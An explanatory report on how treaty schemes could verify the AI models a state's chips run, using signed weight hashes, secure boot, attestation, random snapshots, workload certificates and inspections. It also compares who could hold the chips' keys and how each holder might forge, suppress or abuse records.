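# Roots of trust and key custody in treaty schemes for committing AI model weights

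## What is a weight commitment, and what does it rest on?

A weight commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of an AI model. A state that has handed one over cannot later pass off a different model as the one it ran. Researchers have proposed using these fingerprints to check compliance with AI treaties. The chips in a data centre, or devices attached to them, would log the models they run, and an outside party would compare the log with what the data centre's owner had declared. The state that controls the chips and must show compliance is the host state (computer scientists usually call it the "Prover"). The outside party, a rival state or an international body, is the verifier.

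The log does not depend much on what a treaty forbids. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules as different as mandatory safety tests, limits on military models and the sharing of models between countries. They observe that most of the checking problem is the same for all of these rules, since somebody has to establish which models, data and code the chips actually ran. Nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of the technology for doing so.

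### The parts of the scheme

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a host state will not show them to a rival. It can instead share a hash of the weights, which is a short string produced by a public procedure called a hash function. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data or find other data that gives the same hash. The host state can therefore hand over the hash now and produce the weights later, and the verifier can check that the two match. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest using several hash functions in parallel for extra assurance. However, a hash can identify only exact copies. If the host state changes one weight in a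 billion, the hash changes completely. Identifying the edited model would require a different kind of fingerprint, which is harder to design.

A digital signature shows who made a record. The signer makes it with a secret signing key, and anyone can check it with a linked public key, which cannot be used to make signatures. Anyone who copies the signing key can forge signatures that are indistinguishable from real ones. Key custody covers who generates, stores, uses and can revoke the signing key. The chipmaker, the host state or the verifier might have custody, or they might divide it through a threshold signature, which a set number of key holders must make together.

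In these proposals, a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would do the hashing and signing. Secure boot is a hardware check that lets the chip start only with firmware signed with an approved key. That key usually belongs to the chip's vendor, as Baker and colleagues note, although it may be feasible to let a verifier approve the firmware instead. The chip depends on at least two secrets, its own signing key and the key used to approve its firmware. Remote attestation lets a verifier check from a distance what the chip is running. The verifier sends a new random number each time, so that an old response cannot be reused. The chip signs that number together with a hash of its firmware, and the verifier compares the hash with that of the agreed version. Confidential computing builds on attestation to run a program on data that even the machine's operator cannot read.

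A root of trust is the component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. In secure boot, it is the circuit that checks the firmware. In remote attestation, Harack and colleagues explain, it is a private key inside the chip, and the results hold only if nobody has compromised that key. Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who worry about other customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between that product and one that could resist a state with physical access to the chips as substantial but narrowing. Engineers protect roots of trust with tamper-evident hardware, which keeps traces of interference that an inspector can find, or tamper-proof hardware, which prevents interference or disables itself when interference begins.

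### One record from start to finish

Suppose a chip holds a model with four weights: 12, 50, 33 and 8. The chip's firmware computes a toy hash by multiplying each weight by its position in the list, adding the results, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The sum is 12 + 100 + 99 + 32 = 243, so the hash is 49.

The chip's signing key is the number 27. Its public key, which the verifier holds, is the pair 187 and 3. To sign, the chip raises 49 to the 27th power, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder, 179. The record is now "49, signed 179". (A real chip would sign its serial number and the time as well, so that nobody could present an old record as a new one.)

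*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the proposal that much of this work builds on, describes two ways to keep the record safe. The firmware can store the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The weights stay in the host state's storage.

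Months later, the verifier picks this record. It cubes 179, divides by 187 and gets a remainder of 49, so the signature is valid. It then asks for the weights, and the host state produces 12, 50, 33 and 8, ideally inside a secured facility that reports only the result. Their hash is again 49, so the weights match the record.

The toy scheme has two weaknesses that a real scheme must avoid. First, the weights 14, 49, 33 and 8 also hash to 49, so the host state could have produced those instead. With a modern hash function, nobody can find such a substitute. Second, anyone who notices that 187 is 11 × 17 can calculate the signing key from the public key. Real keys of this type, known as RSA keys, use numbers far too large for anyone to factor by known methods. Elliptic-curve signatures rely on a different hard problem.

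Such assumptions can fail, and some came into doubt in December 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, which aim to withstand quantum computers. The NSA acted partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, according to the advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Officials saw no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the newer signature standard ML-DSA is holding up. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) finds the inference plausible but unproven,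 since the NSA's older guidance already left those curves out.

Researchers are also examining the newer schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although no production system was at risk. The company later reported a new quantum method of attacking ML-DSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes this method as no immediate danger.

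For a treaty, a broken signature algorithm would be worse than a stolen key, because a forger could derive every chip's signing key from its public key without touching the hardware. Hash functions use neither RSA nor elliptic curves, so the current doubts about those methods apply to the signature but not the hash. Records the verifier already holds would also remain useful. But chips may stay in service for years, so permanently fixing one signature algorithm in silicon would be a large risk.

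### Three ways to spoil the record

A false record can pass every check if someone has copied the signing key. With a copy of the key, 27, the host state can write its own log. It invents the harmless weights 10, 20, 30 and 40, which hash to 9, and signs 9 as 15. The verifier cubes 15, divides by 187 and gets a remainder of 9, then later receives four weights that match, although no model with those weights ever ran. The host state also has to stop the chip's genuine record from getting out, but it controls the building and the cable. The verifier could abuse a copied key too, by adding a record that no weights will ever match and accusing the host state of hiding the matching weights.

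Altered firmware can misuse the key without removing it from the chip. For example, the chip could run the weights 12, 50, 33 and 8 while the firmware hashes a different region of memory, where the host state has stored 10, 20, 30 and 40. The false hash would then carry a valid signature. The firmware could also skip logging whenever it receives a secret instruction. Secure boot blocks such firmware only if the party that approves firmware is honest and careful. Shavit raises the possibility that a chipmaker and a host state might collude on approved firmware with a backdoor that turns logging off.

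Attestation does not detect a dishonest hashing circuit, because the circuit lies below the firmware. A hidden malicious change like this to a chip's design or manufacture is called a hardware Trojan. The approved firmware requests a hash of the right weights, but the circuit returns 9 instead of 49. It may do so only when a rare pattern appears in the data. If the host state has other weights ready that hash to 9, the fraud succeeds. If 9 matches nothing, an honest host state will produce its true weights, the verifier will compute 49, and the host state will appear to have cheated.

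### Four properties

These failures damage different things, and it helps to have names for them:

- Authenticity: a genuine device made the record, and nobody has altered it since.
- Binding: the hash is of the weights that really ran.
- Completeness: nothing ran without leaving a record.
- Confidentiality: the record leaks nothing else.

A signature by itself provides only authenticity, and only while nobody outside the device has the key. A scheme must get the other properties another way.

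Cryptographers use "binding" in a narrower sense, to mean that nobody can find a second set of data that fits a given hash. A good hash function provides this property, but it cannot secure the link between the data and the computation, which depends on the firmware, the circuit and the timing. A host state that knows when the next hash is due can swap in other weights just beforehand, even if every component works as designed. Shavit therefore wants the chip to take its snapshots at random times.

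Completeness is harder to prove because it is a negative claim. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of many kinds. Random checks help less here than they do elsewhere, because they can only sample records that exist. If a fraction *p* of those records is false, *k* random checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks expose a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however large the log. To limit what missing records could hide, a verifier can compare the declared work with the chips' total capacity, since the more capacity that work accounts for, the less remains for anything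 else. Baker and colleagues also think that secure boot might be able to enforce logging, so that a host state could neither delete a record nor refrain from making one. Even then, the guarantee would extend only to chips the verifier knows about, and not to a secret data centre, which produces no log.

A hash reveals nothing usable about weights that nobody else has, but it can reveal that the host state is running an openly published model, because a verifier could hash every such model and look for a match. Mixing a random number into the data before hashing prevents this comparison, but something has to choose the number, and a dishonest device could hide a message in it. The time at which a hash leaves the building can also carry a message. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the hashes pass through a component that resets their timing before they reach the verifier.

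### Distrust in both directions

Verification papers often focus on a host state that cheats. Shavit models it as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. It may also have the support of a government hacking service and be able to corrupt the supply chain, so the verifier worries about both forged and missing records.

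The host state has its own fears. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices, which would sit beside some of the most valuable data the country owns, could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose keeping many of these devices off the internet, partly so that the verifier cannot message them all at once. The verifier could also sabotage a data centre without a hidden function. In the version of Shavit's scheme where a chip waits for the verifier's server to acknowledge each record, the verifier could halt the data centre by not answering.

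According to Harack and colleagues, a similar fear led Saddam Hussein to obstruct United Nations inspectors. He worried that they would expose how his security apparatus worked and so help foreign powers attack his regime. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that what a state must show to prove compliance may also make it less safe.

So it matters a great deal who makes the hardware. The host state suspects a device supplied by the verifier of spying, while the verifier suspects one supplied by the host state of forging its output. Cankaya and colleagues address these suspicions with two requirements. The host state must be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic. The verifier must receive only hashes, and the host state must be able to confirm that the device computes and sends them correctly.

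To rule out espionage, Baker and colleagues would let the host state scan the devices and take a random sample apart. But each device contains a signing key, and an examination thorough enough to rule out espionage may also reveal that key. The verifier would then have no reason to trust anything the device signs.

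## How would chips log the weights they run?

In Shavit's 2023 proposal, the AI chip keeps its own log, so it needs no attached device. He designed the proposal to expose large training runs that break a treaty's rules. Later proposals have extended the log to cover models already in use, and researchers have built prototypes of some parts.

### Shavit's scheme, step by step

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so its developer splits the weights into pieces called shards and puts one on each chip. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and the chip updates them after every training step. Shavit's scheme logs each chip's current shard.

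At every clock tick, the chip has a tiny chance of receiving an interrupt, a signal that makes it stop and run its firmware. Shavit's worked figures use an average of one interrupt per chip every ten days. The firmware freezes the computation and sends a copy of the shard to the server's main processor, which saves it in the host state's storage. The firmware also hashes the shard and either stores the hash on the chip or sends the signed hash to the verifier's server. Storing it on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection.

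The host state has to preserve the saved shards, because losing them would look the same as hiding them. It could not recreate a lost shard by repeating the training, since small hardware-level differences make otherwise identical runs diverge, and even the slightest difference changes the hash.

A shard that matches its hash is little evidence that the host state followed the rules, because the verifier does not know the rest of the model or how the host state trained it. Shavit therefore requires the host state to keep a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at various points in the run. The verifier at first receives only hashes of the transcript. Later, the host state loads the real transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a small, isolated group of chips that both sides trust. The cluster repeats selected segments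 of the training and checks that the results come close to the saved copies and the logged shard. Nobody has a version of this test that is provably hard to fool. Researchers have beaten an earlier version, and a state might spend more on faking a transcript than it spent on the original run.

The scheme depends on every monitored chip running the logging firmware. Secure boot would enforce this if the chipmaker signed only firmware that keeps the log. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. However, the chipmaker may have already signed older versions without logging, and those signatures remain valid. Shavit proposes anti-rollback protection, which stops a chip from returning to an earlier version. A host state could also delay the update until just before an inspection, so he proposes that chips attest well in advance that they have installed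 it.

In the last step, inspectors physically examine randomly chosen chips. An inspector can visit the data centre, or the host state can remove the storage from the server and ship the chip to a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number to confirm that the host state still has the chip it declared, then reads the logged hashes and looks for damage to the logging mechanism. Shavit includes this step because he accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat both attestation and secure boot. He expects most such attacks to leave visible damage, but the scheme fails against any that do not.

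Two practical problems remain open. The first is that the firmware has to locate the weights, which different training programs put in different parts of memory. It could log the regions that the host state says contain weights, along with a copy of the running program, so that the verifier can check the claim later. More intrusively, a server that the verifier trusts could approve each program before it runs. The second problem is that AI chips also do work such as climate modelling, and there is no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. Until there is, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and the scheme would cover only the chips that the host state allows the verifier to monitor.

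### How many chips must the verifier inspect?

A large run uses many chips, and the verifier has to catch only one of them. Shavit gives a formula for *s*, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)] × (*T*<sub>m</sub> / *T*)

where *q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e<sup>−*f T*<sub>m</sub></sup>)

The symbols mean:

- *p*: the probability with which the verifier wants to catch the run
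- *H*: the number of arithmetic operations that makes a run count as large
- *a*: the number of operations one chip can do in a day
- *T*: the length of the run in days
- *C*: the number of chips the host state owns
- *f*: the average number of snapshots a chip takes each day
- *T*<sub>m</sub>: the length of a monitoring period in days
- *q*: the chance that one randomly chosen chip gives the run away (a shorthand added here to split the formula in two)

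The run needs at least *H*/*aT* chips, so dividing by *C* gives the chance that a random chip took part. The second factor in *q* is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period. Each inspection misses the run with probability 1 − *q*, and the verifier needs enough inspections to bring the chance that they all miss it down to 1 − *p*. The formula ends with *T*<sub>m</sub>/*T* because a run that lasts several periods goes through several rounds of inspection.

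The guarantee applies to runs of at least 2*H* operations. Only snapshots from the second half of a run count as evidence, because the host state might have stopped the run at a snapshot taken in the first *H* operations.

In this example, the threshold is 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup>, just above this threshold. The host state owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each able to do 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection.

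The run needs about 3,819 chips, or 3.82% of the total. Each has about a 95% chance (1 − e<sup>−3</sup>) of having taken a snapshot, so *q* is about 0.0363. The formula gives 62.3 inspections a month, or roughly 760 a year. Shavit's table lists 771, which matches the formula's result for a run that lasts a year on about 314 chips. Either way, the verifier inspects less than 1% of the chips each year.

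Smaller runs are much harder to catch. With the same 100,000 chips, Shavit's table gives 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations), but only 60 for a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He calculates that the host state would lower the chance of detection by less than 5% if it used fewer chips for longer. Using more chips for less time would raise the chance of detection.

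Several companies or states could each lend a few chips to one forbidden run, so Shavit also considers treating the whole world as a single owner. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

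These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on the verifier being able to sample any chip. If the host state in the example could exempt 4% of its chips from logging, it would have 4,000 unmonitored chips, enough for the entire run.

The number of inspections also depends on how often the chips take snapshots. At one snapshot per chip every 100 days, the verifier in the example would need about 2,800 inspections a year instead of 760. More frequent snapshots would slow the training, because the chips work in step and one chip paused for a snapshot may hold up all the others. Even at the original rate, 3,819 chips would produce about 382 interruptions a day, or one every four minutes. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how fast a chip can copy and hash its shard.

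### Workload certificates

Shavit's log is a set of random snapshots from which the verifier reconstructs a training run. Baker and colleagues outline a more ambitious scheme, in which the chips sign a workload certificate for every job, recording how they produced the result. The certificate might state that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model wrote a given text in response to a given input. Secure boot would ensure that the chips run system software (the firmware and operating system) that issues these certificates.

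When the host state loads a job, it first declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model). It also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.

The system software then tests the declaration against the code and the data moving through the chips. It has to look for patterns that are hard to avoid, rather than treat the cluster's output as the model, because the host state could encode a forbidden model in harmless-looking output. During training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so the real weights should be involved in that traffic.

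The system software could run these tests itself. Alternatively, the verifier could run tests through confidential computing without fully disclosing them to the host state, or the software could sign a log of the data for the verifier to test later. The same methods could show whether a model has the properties a treaty requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. Identifying models and data that a host state has deliberately disguised is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Shavit has the same difficulty with finding the weights, but here the software has to solve it for every job.

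Even if every certificate is true, the host state could hand over those for permitted jobs and delete the others. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to expose the gap:

- A counter: the chip keeps a count of its certificates that can only go up, for instance by burning tiny fuses. If the counter reads 1,204 and the host state produces 1,203 certificates, one is missing. As in attestation, a new random number with each request rules out old readings.
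- Continuous power: the chip keeps its certificates in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier gives the chip a password at start-up and later asks for it back. A chip that has lost power in the meantime cannot answer.
- Compute accounting: each certificate includes the computing time the job used, for comparison with the chips' total capacity.
- Offline licensing: the chip sends out its certificates at intervals and limits its own functions unless it receives a confirmation in time.

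Compute accounting can be too imprecise to rule out a forbidden run. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the forbidden run needs about 2.75 million of them, or 3.8%, if the chips work at full speed. If breakdowns and idle time leave 4% of the hours unexplained, those hours would be enough for the run.

Licensing closes the gap more firmly, but it gives whoever issues the licences a way to shut the data centre down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) present licensing as an option for when the risks justify it and name protection against tampering as an open challenge. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version. A few of the host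 state's own chips would approve licence requests while the verifier monitors all communication with them, so the verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

The host state might also try to work around the system software. Many chips let their owner turn secure boot off, so the state could do that, run a forbidden job, and turn it on again afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose revealing this with another counter, which would advance whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Vendors could instead remove the option to disable secure boot, but those that have tried have left flaws that attackers could exploit. A host state might also connect unaltered chips to doctored ones that log nothing. To prevent that, each unaltered chip could require the other chips in its cluster to present a certificate signed by the verifier.

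### What have engineers built so far?

Today's chips do not keep this kind of log. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed logging. Its firmware is closed to outsiders, and anyone who controls the server can reset or forge the chip's activity counters. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no vendor sells a product that certifies which model and input produced each output, although academic research supports the idea. Baker and colleagues mention a limited 2023 open-source version of workload certificates. More recent prototypes address separate parts of the problem.

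One part of the problem is speed, because an ordinary hash function works through data in sequence, which is slow for large models. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a conventional processor can take up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. If every interruption in the earlier example lasted that long and stopped the whole run, the run would lose more than a tenth of its time. Their system splits the weights into blocks, hashes many blocks at once on the AI chip, and combines the results into one hash. It authenticates models up to 269 times faster than their baseline on a conventional processor. This supports Shavit's assumption that hashing would add little overhead if the firmware could use the AI chip's computing power.

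Sentry, however, was designed to protect an honest user from someone who tampers with a model before it reaches the chip, whereas in a treaty the user is the suspect. When Sentry signs a model, it copies the signing key into the AI chip's memory, where a host state would have a good chance of stealing the key. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to hashing and proposes linking it to Intel's attestation system, so that hashing, signing and computation happen inside the same protected area.

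The prototype closest to a workload certificate is *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which runs on an Intel processor and an H100. A program inside a protected virtual machine hashes a job's inputs, runs the job, hashes the outputs and adds a signed report from the H100. Intel's hardware signs the whole package. The system handles training, fine-tuning and chat sessions, and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. It can also cover training data that is too large for protected memory, using a hash that is updated one record at a time and doesn't depend on the order of the records.

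The researchers checked their protocol with a software tool, which confirmed that the security guarantees hold under their assumptions. Several of those assumptions would fail under a treaty. The researchers trust Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and exclude physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the wires between the processor and its memory. A host state would have plenty of time to mount such attacks. Someone also has to request each certificate, and nothing forces the host state to do so before it runs a job. The prototype therefore offers authenticity and binding if the hardware can be trusted, but it does not offer completeness.

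Deployed models are easier to log than models in training, because their weights stay the same. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the hash along with a new random number. Because asking the hardware for an attestation with every answer would be slow, the system creates a signing key in protected memory, has the hardware attest to that key once, and uses the key from then on. This adds another key that an attacker could steal. Hashing only at start-up would not work for training, since the hash would be out of date after a single step.

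Attestation has also started to cover groups of chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said the central limitation of NVIDIA's confidential computing was that it didn't support jobs running on several AI chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described systems that encrypt the links between several chips and let an outsider verify the whole setup. Frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, so a treaty log would need similar protection across a whole cluster.

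A separate secure processor could also do the logging instead of the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss one that would save snapshots of the chip's memory. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. This would reduce the verifier's reliance on the AI chip's firmware, but both sides would have to trust the new processor.

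### Who has to be honest at each step?

The on-chip versions require much trust in the chipmaker, which designs the secure boot circuit, writes the firmware and holds the key used to approve it. The H100's root of trust consists of keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. Anyone checking a certificate from the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues has to rely on Intel and NVIDIA.

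Shavit admits that collusion to disable logging is possible. Inspections might not expose it, because the inspector would find an undamaged chip running firmware with a valid signature. He says only that verifiers may need more confidence in the firmware when dealing with powerful states. Elsewhere he recommends open-source roots of trust, whose designs a verifier could examine for backdoors.

The table combines the steps of Shavit's scheme with those of workload certificates.

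| Step | What must be honest | Who would normally control it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip starts only with approved firmware | The firmware-signing key and the secure boot circuit | The chipmaker |
| The chip refuses older firmware | The anti-rollback hardware | The chipmaker designs it; the host state has the chip |
| The firmware takes a snapshot at a random time | The random number generator and the firmware | The chipmaker |
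| The system software finds the weights | The host state's declaration, or the software that checks it | The host state makes the declaration; the chipmaker usually approves the software |
| The chip hashes the weights | The firmware and the circuits that do the hashing | The chipmaker and the factory that makes the chip |
| The host state stores the weights | Nothing, because altered weights will not match the hash | The host state |
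| The chip stores the hash | The memory that only the firmware can write to | The chipmaker designs it; the host state has the chip |
| Or the chip signs the hash and sends it out | The chip's signing key and the server that receives the hash | The chipmaker usually installs the key; the host state has the chip; the verifier chooses or runs the server |
| The verifier checks the chip's attestation | The attestation key and the reference hashes of approved firmware | The chipmaker |
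| A counter exposes missing certificates | The counter and the firmware that advances it | The chipmaker designs them; the host state has the chip |
| A licence keeps the chip running | The key that signs licences | The verifier, several states together, or host state chips that the verifier monitors |
| An inspector examines sampled chips | The register of chips, the random selection and the inspector | An international body keeps the register; the verifier selects and inspects |
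| A trusted cluster repeats parts of the training | The cluster's chips and software | A neutral third party, or both sides jointly |

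## Who could hold the keys, and what could each holder do?

The chipmaker controls most of the keys that today's AI chips depend on. A treaty could leave them with the chipmaker, or hand some of them to the host state, the verifier or an international inspectorate. Any of these holders could abuse its keys, and the damage would depend on which keys it has and whether it can also access the chip.

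### Five keys

Each of these keys is a pair made up of a secret key and a public key, like 27 and its public counterpart in the toy example. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or authority.

- Device identity key: a secret that is different in every chip and stays the same for the chip's whole life. Anyone with a copy can sign as if they were that chip.
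- Manufacturer's root key: the key that the chipmaker uses, usually through intermediate keys, to certify that a chip is genuine. The public half circulates in a root certificate. Anyone with the secret half could certify a chip that doesn't exist, such as a program on a laptop.
- Firmware-signing key: the key that approves firmware. Its holder could approve a version that keeps no log.
- Licence key: the key that signs permissions to keep running, in designs where a chip needs them. The chip has only the public half.
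- Record-signing key: the key that would sign weight commitments. Current AI chips have no key for this purpose. The logging firmware could create one, and the chip could certify it during attestation.

A verifier can rely less on the root key by recording every chip's public key at registration. A certificate for an invented chip would then be useless, but a copied device identity key would still work because it matches the register.

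### Where NVIDIA and Huawei keep them now

NVIDIA keeps much of its design secret, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's security system from patents, presentations and experiments. Fuses in the silicon hold the device identity key, which is permanently set during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's patents, only one small security processor on the chip can read the key.

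When the H100 starts, it measures parts of its own configuration, including certain fuses, and derives an attestation key from the results. It signs its reports with this key, which it certifies with its device identity key. To check a report, a verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key through the device identity key, an NVIDIA provisioning authority and the chip's model to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the copy supplied by the driver software.

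NVIDIA also runs the services that complete the check. The verifier uses one server to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates and another to get the reference hashes of approved firmware. A verifier that uses a different company's service may still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service, for example, forwards evidence from NVIDIA chips to NVIDIA and passes on the signed answer.

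The firmware-signing key also belongs to NVIDIA, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). For another product, the security chip in its switch trays (which hold networking equipment), NVIDIA says it keeps the root key in an internal service and a second-level key at its headquarters. Each manufacturing facility has its own key for certifying devices, so NVIDIA could revoke a stolen facility key without affecting devices from the other facilities.

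Huawei has a similar system for Kunpeng, its server processor. According to Huawei's *Factory Process (Provisioning)*, the factory burns a unique key into each chip, applies for an identity certificate, and then burns in that certificate and its private key. This order suggests that the private key first exists outside the chip, where somebody could copy it. Customers cannot load these secrets at their own sites.

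During secure boot, the Kunpeng processor's permanent start-up code hashes the public key that comes with the firmware and compares the result with a hash stored in the fuses, according to Huawei's *Secure Boot*. If the hashes match, the processor then checks the firmware's signature.

Huawei's Ascend chips, which unlike Kunpeng are AI chips, have their own hardware root of trust, according to a Huawei security white paper (2025). *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for confidential computing on these chips, also relies on a root key that the vendor embeds at manufacture and on firmware that the vendor signs.

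Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker, also has its own root. The root certificate is built into *csv-rs 0.1.0*, Hygon's software library for its processors and accelerators. CNCF (2025), a cloud-software industry group, describes a design that would make Hygon machines less reliant on the chipmaker. It pairs Hygon's attestation with a separate standard security chip, so that outside certificate authorities can also check the machine. The second chip could confirm which software had started, but it could not show whether anyone had copied Hygon's keys.

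### One chip under four custodians

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a data centre in China runs it. China is the host state and the United States is the verifier. The chip numbers its weight commitments, and the latest is number 88. It also needs a new licence every 30 days. In each arrangement below, one party holds the firmware-signing and licence keys and a copy of the chip's identity key.

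Having **the manufacturer** hold the keys is closest to today's arrangement. China cannot approve its own firmware, which reassures the United States. But the manufacturer is an American company subject to American law, so the US government might order it to sign altered firmware or forge a record. The factory in Taiwan may also have a copy of the identity key, and if an employee sold it to China, China could forge a log that looks harmless.

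Numbering the records would help China contest a false accusation. If the United States produced a forged record 88, China could answer with the genuine one. Two valid signatures on different records with the same number would show that someone had copied the key or that the chip was faulty. A forged record 89 would soon conflict with the chip's own record 89. But the conflict would not show who had the copied key, and China might have created the conflict itself to discredit a genuine record. Numbering gives the United States much less protection, because China could throw away the genuine record 88 and present only a forged one.

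The company could also revoke the chip's certificate, making genuine records worthless without touching the chip. China would notice this immediately, but spying would be harder to detect because altered firmware might hide data in ordinary traffic. Chinese regulators raised a concern of this kind about NVIDIA's H20 chip in 2025. If Huawei made the chip instead, China could give orders to the manufacturer, and the United States would have little more protection than if China held the keys itself.

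**The host state.** China could sign firmware that hashes harmless weights while the chip runs others. The attestation report would not expose this, because China could use the identity key to sign a report containing the approved firmware's hash. It could also delete what the chip had recorded. The United States would see only valid signatures and would need other evidence, such as a physical inspection or a mismatch between the declared work and the chips' capacity. China would have no reason to spy on or disable its own chips, but it might still worry about the American design.

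**The rival state.** The United States could approve firmware with hidden functions, but China controls the building and could refuse to install it. China could also check that the hash of each update matches the version both sides agreed on. This check would only help if China could read that version's source code and build the firmware itself, because the agreed version might already contain the hidden functions.

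The United States could discard a genuine record after receiving it and then accuse China of hiding it. China could protect itself by demanding a signed receipt for every record. China still could not stop the United States from withholding licences, but everyone would know that the United States was responsible.

Even an honest holder of the licence key could have it stolen or destroyed. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that a thief could issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer hardwires the public key into the chip, so nobody could later replace the key pair. Petrie therefore proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each use.

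**An international inspectorate** would have the same technical powers as the United States in the previous arrangement. It would have less reason to abuse them, but either state might infiltrate it or steal its keys. It could reduce this risk by splitting each key among several holders.

In *Part III*, the last part of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest how such a body might oversee production. Each major bloc would keep a representative at the factories. The body would send chips to randomly chosen testing facilities and maintain a register of them. It would examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000 in detail. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But the examination would not detect a copied key, because it looks for altered hardware and copying a key does not alter the chip.

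The table compares the four arrangements for the chip in the example.

| Who holds the keys | Forge or suppress records | Approve altered firmware | Spy on or disable the chip | Would the other side notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American manufacturer | Can forge them, or invalidate them by revoking the certificate | Yes, but China has to install it | Can spy if the data can leave the building; can disable the chip by withholding licences | China would notice a shutdown or a revoked certificate, but might miss hidden functions |
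| China (host state) | Can do both | Yes, and can install it | Has no reason to | The United States could not tell from the records |
| United States (rival state) | Can forge them, or discard those it receives | Yes, but China has to install it | Same as the manufacturer | China would notice a shutdown and could contest forgeries, but might miss hidden functions |
| International inspectorate | Can forge them, or discard those it receives | Yes, but China has to install it | Same as the manufacturer | Both states would depend on their representatives inside it |

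### Taking firmware approval away from the vendor

If the verifier doesn't trust the vendor, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's key and giving a chosen verifier the authority to approve firmware. They describe revocation as a common feature of cryptographic systems that keeps a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness.

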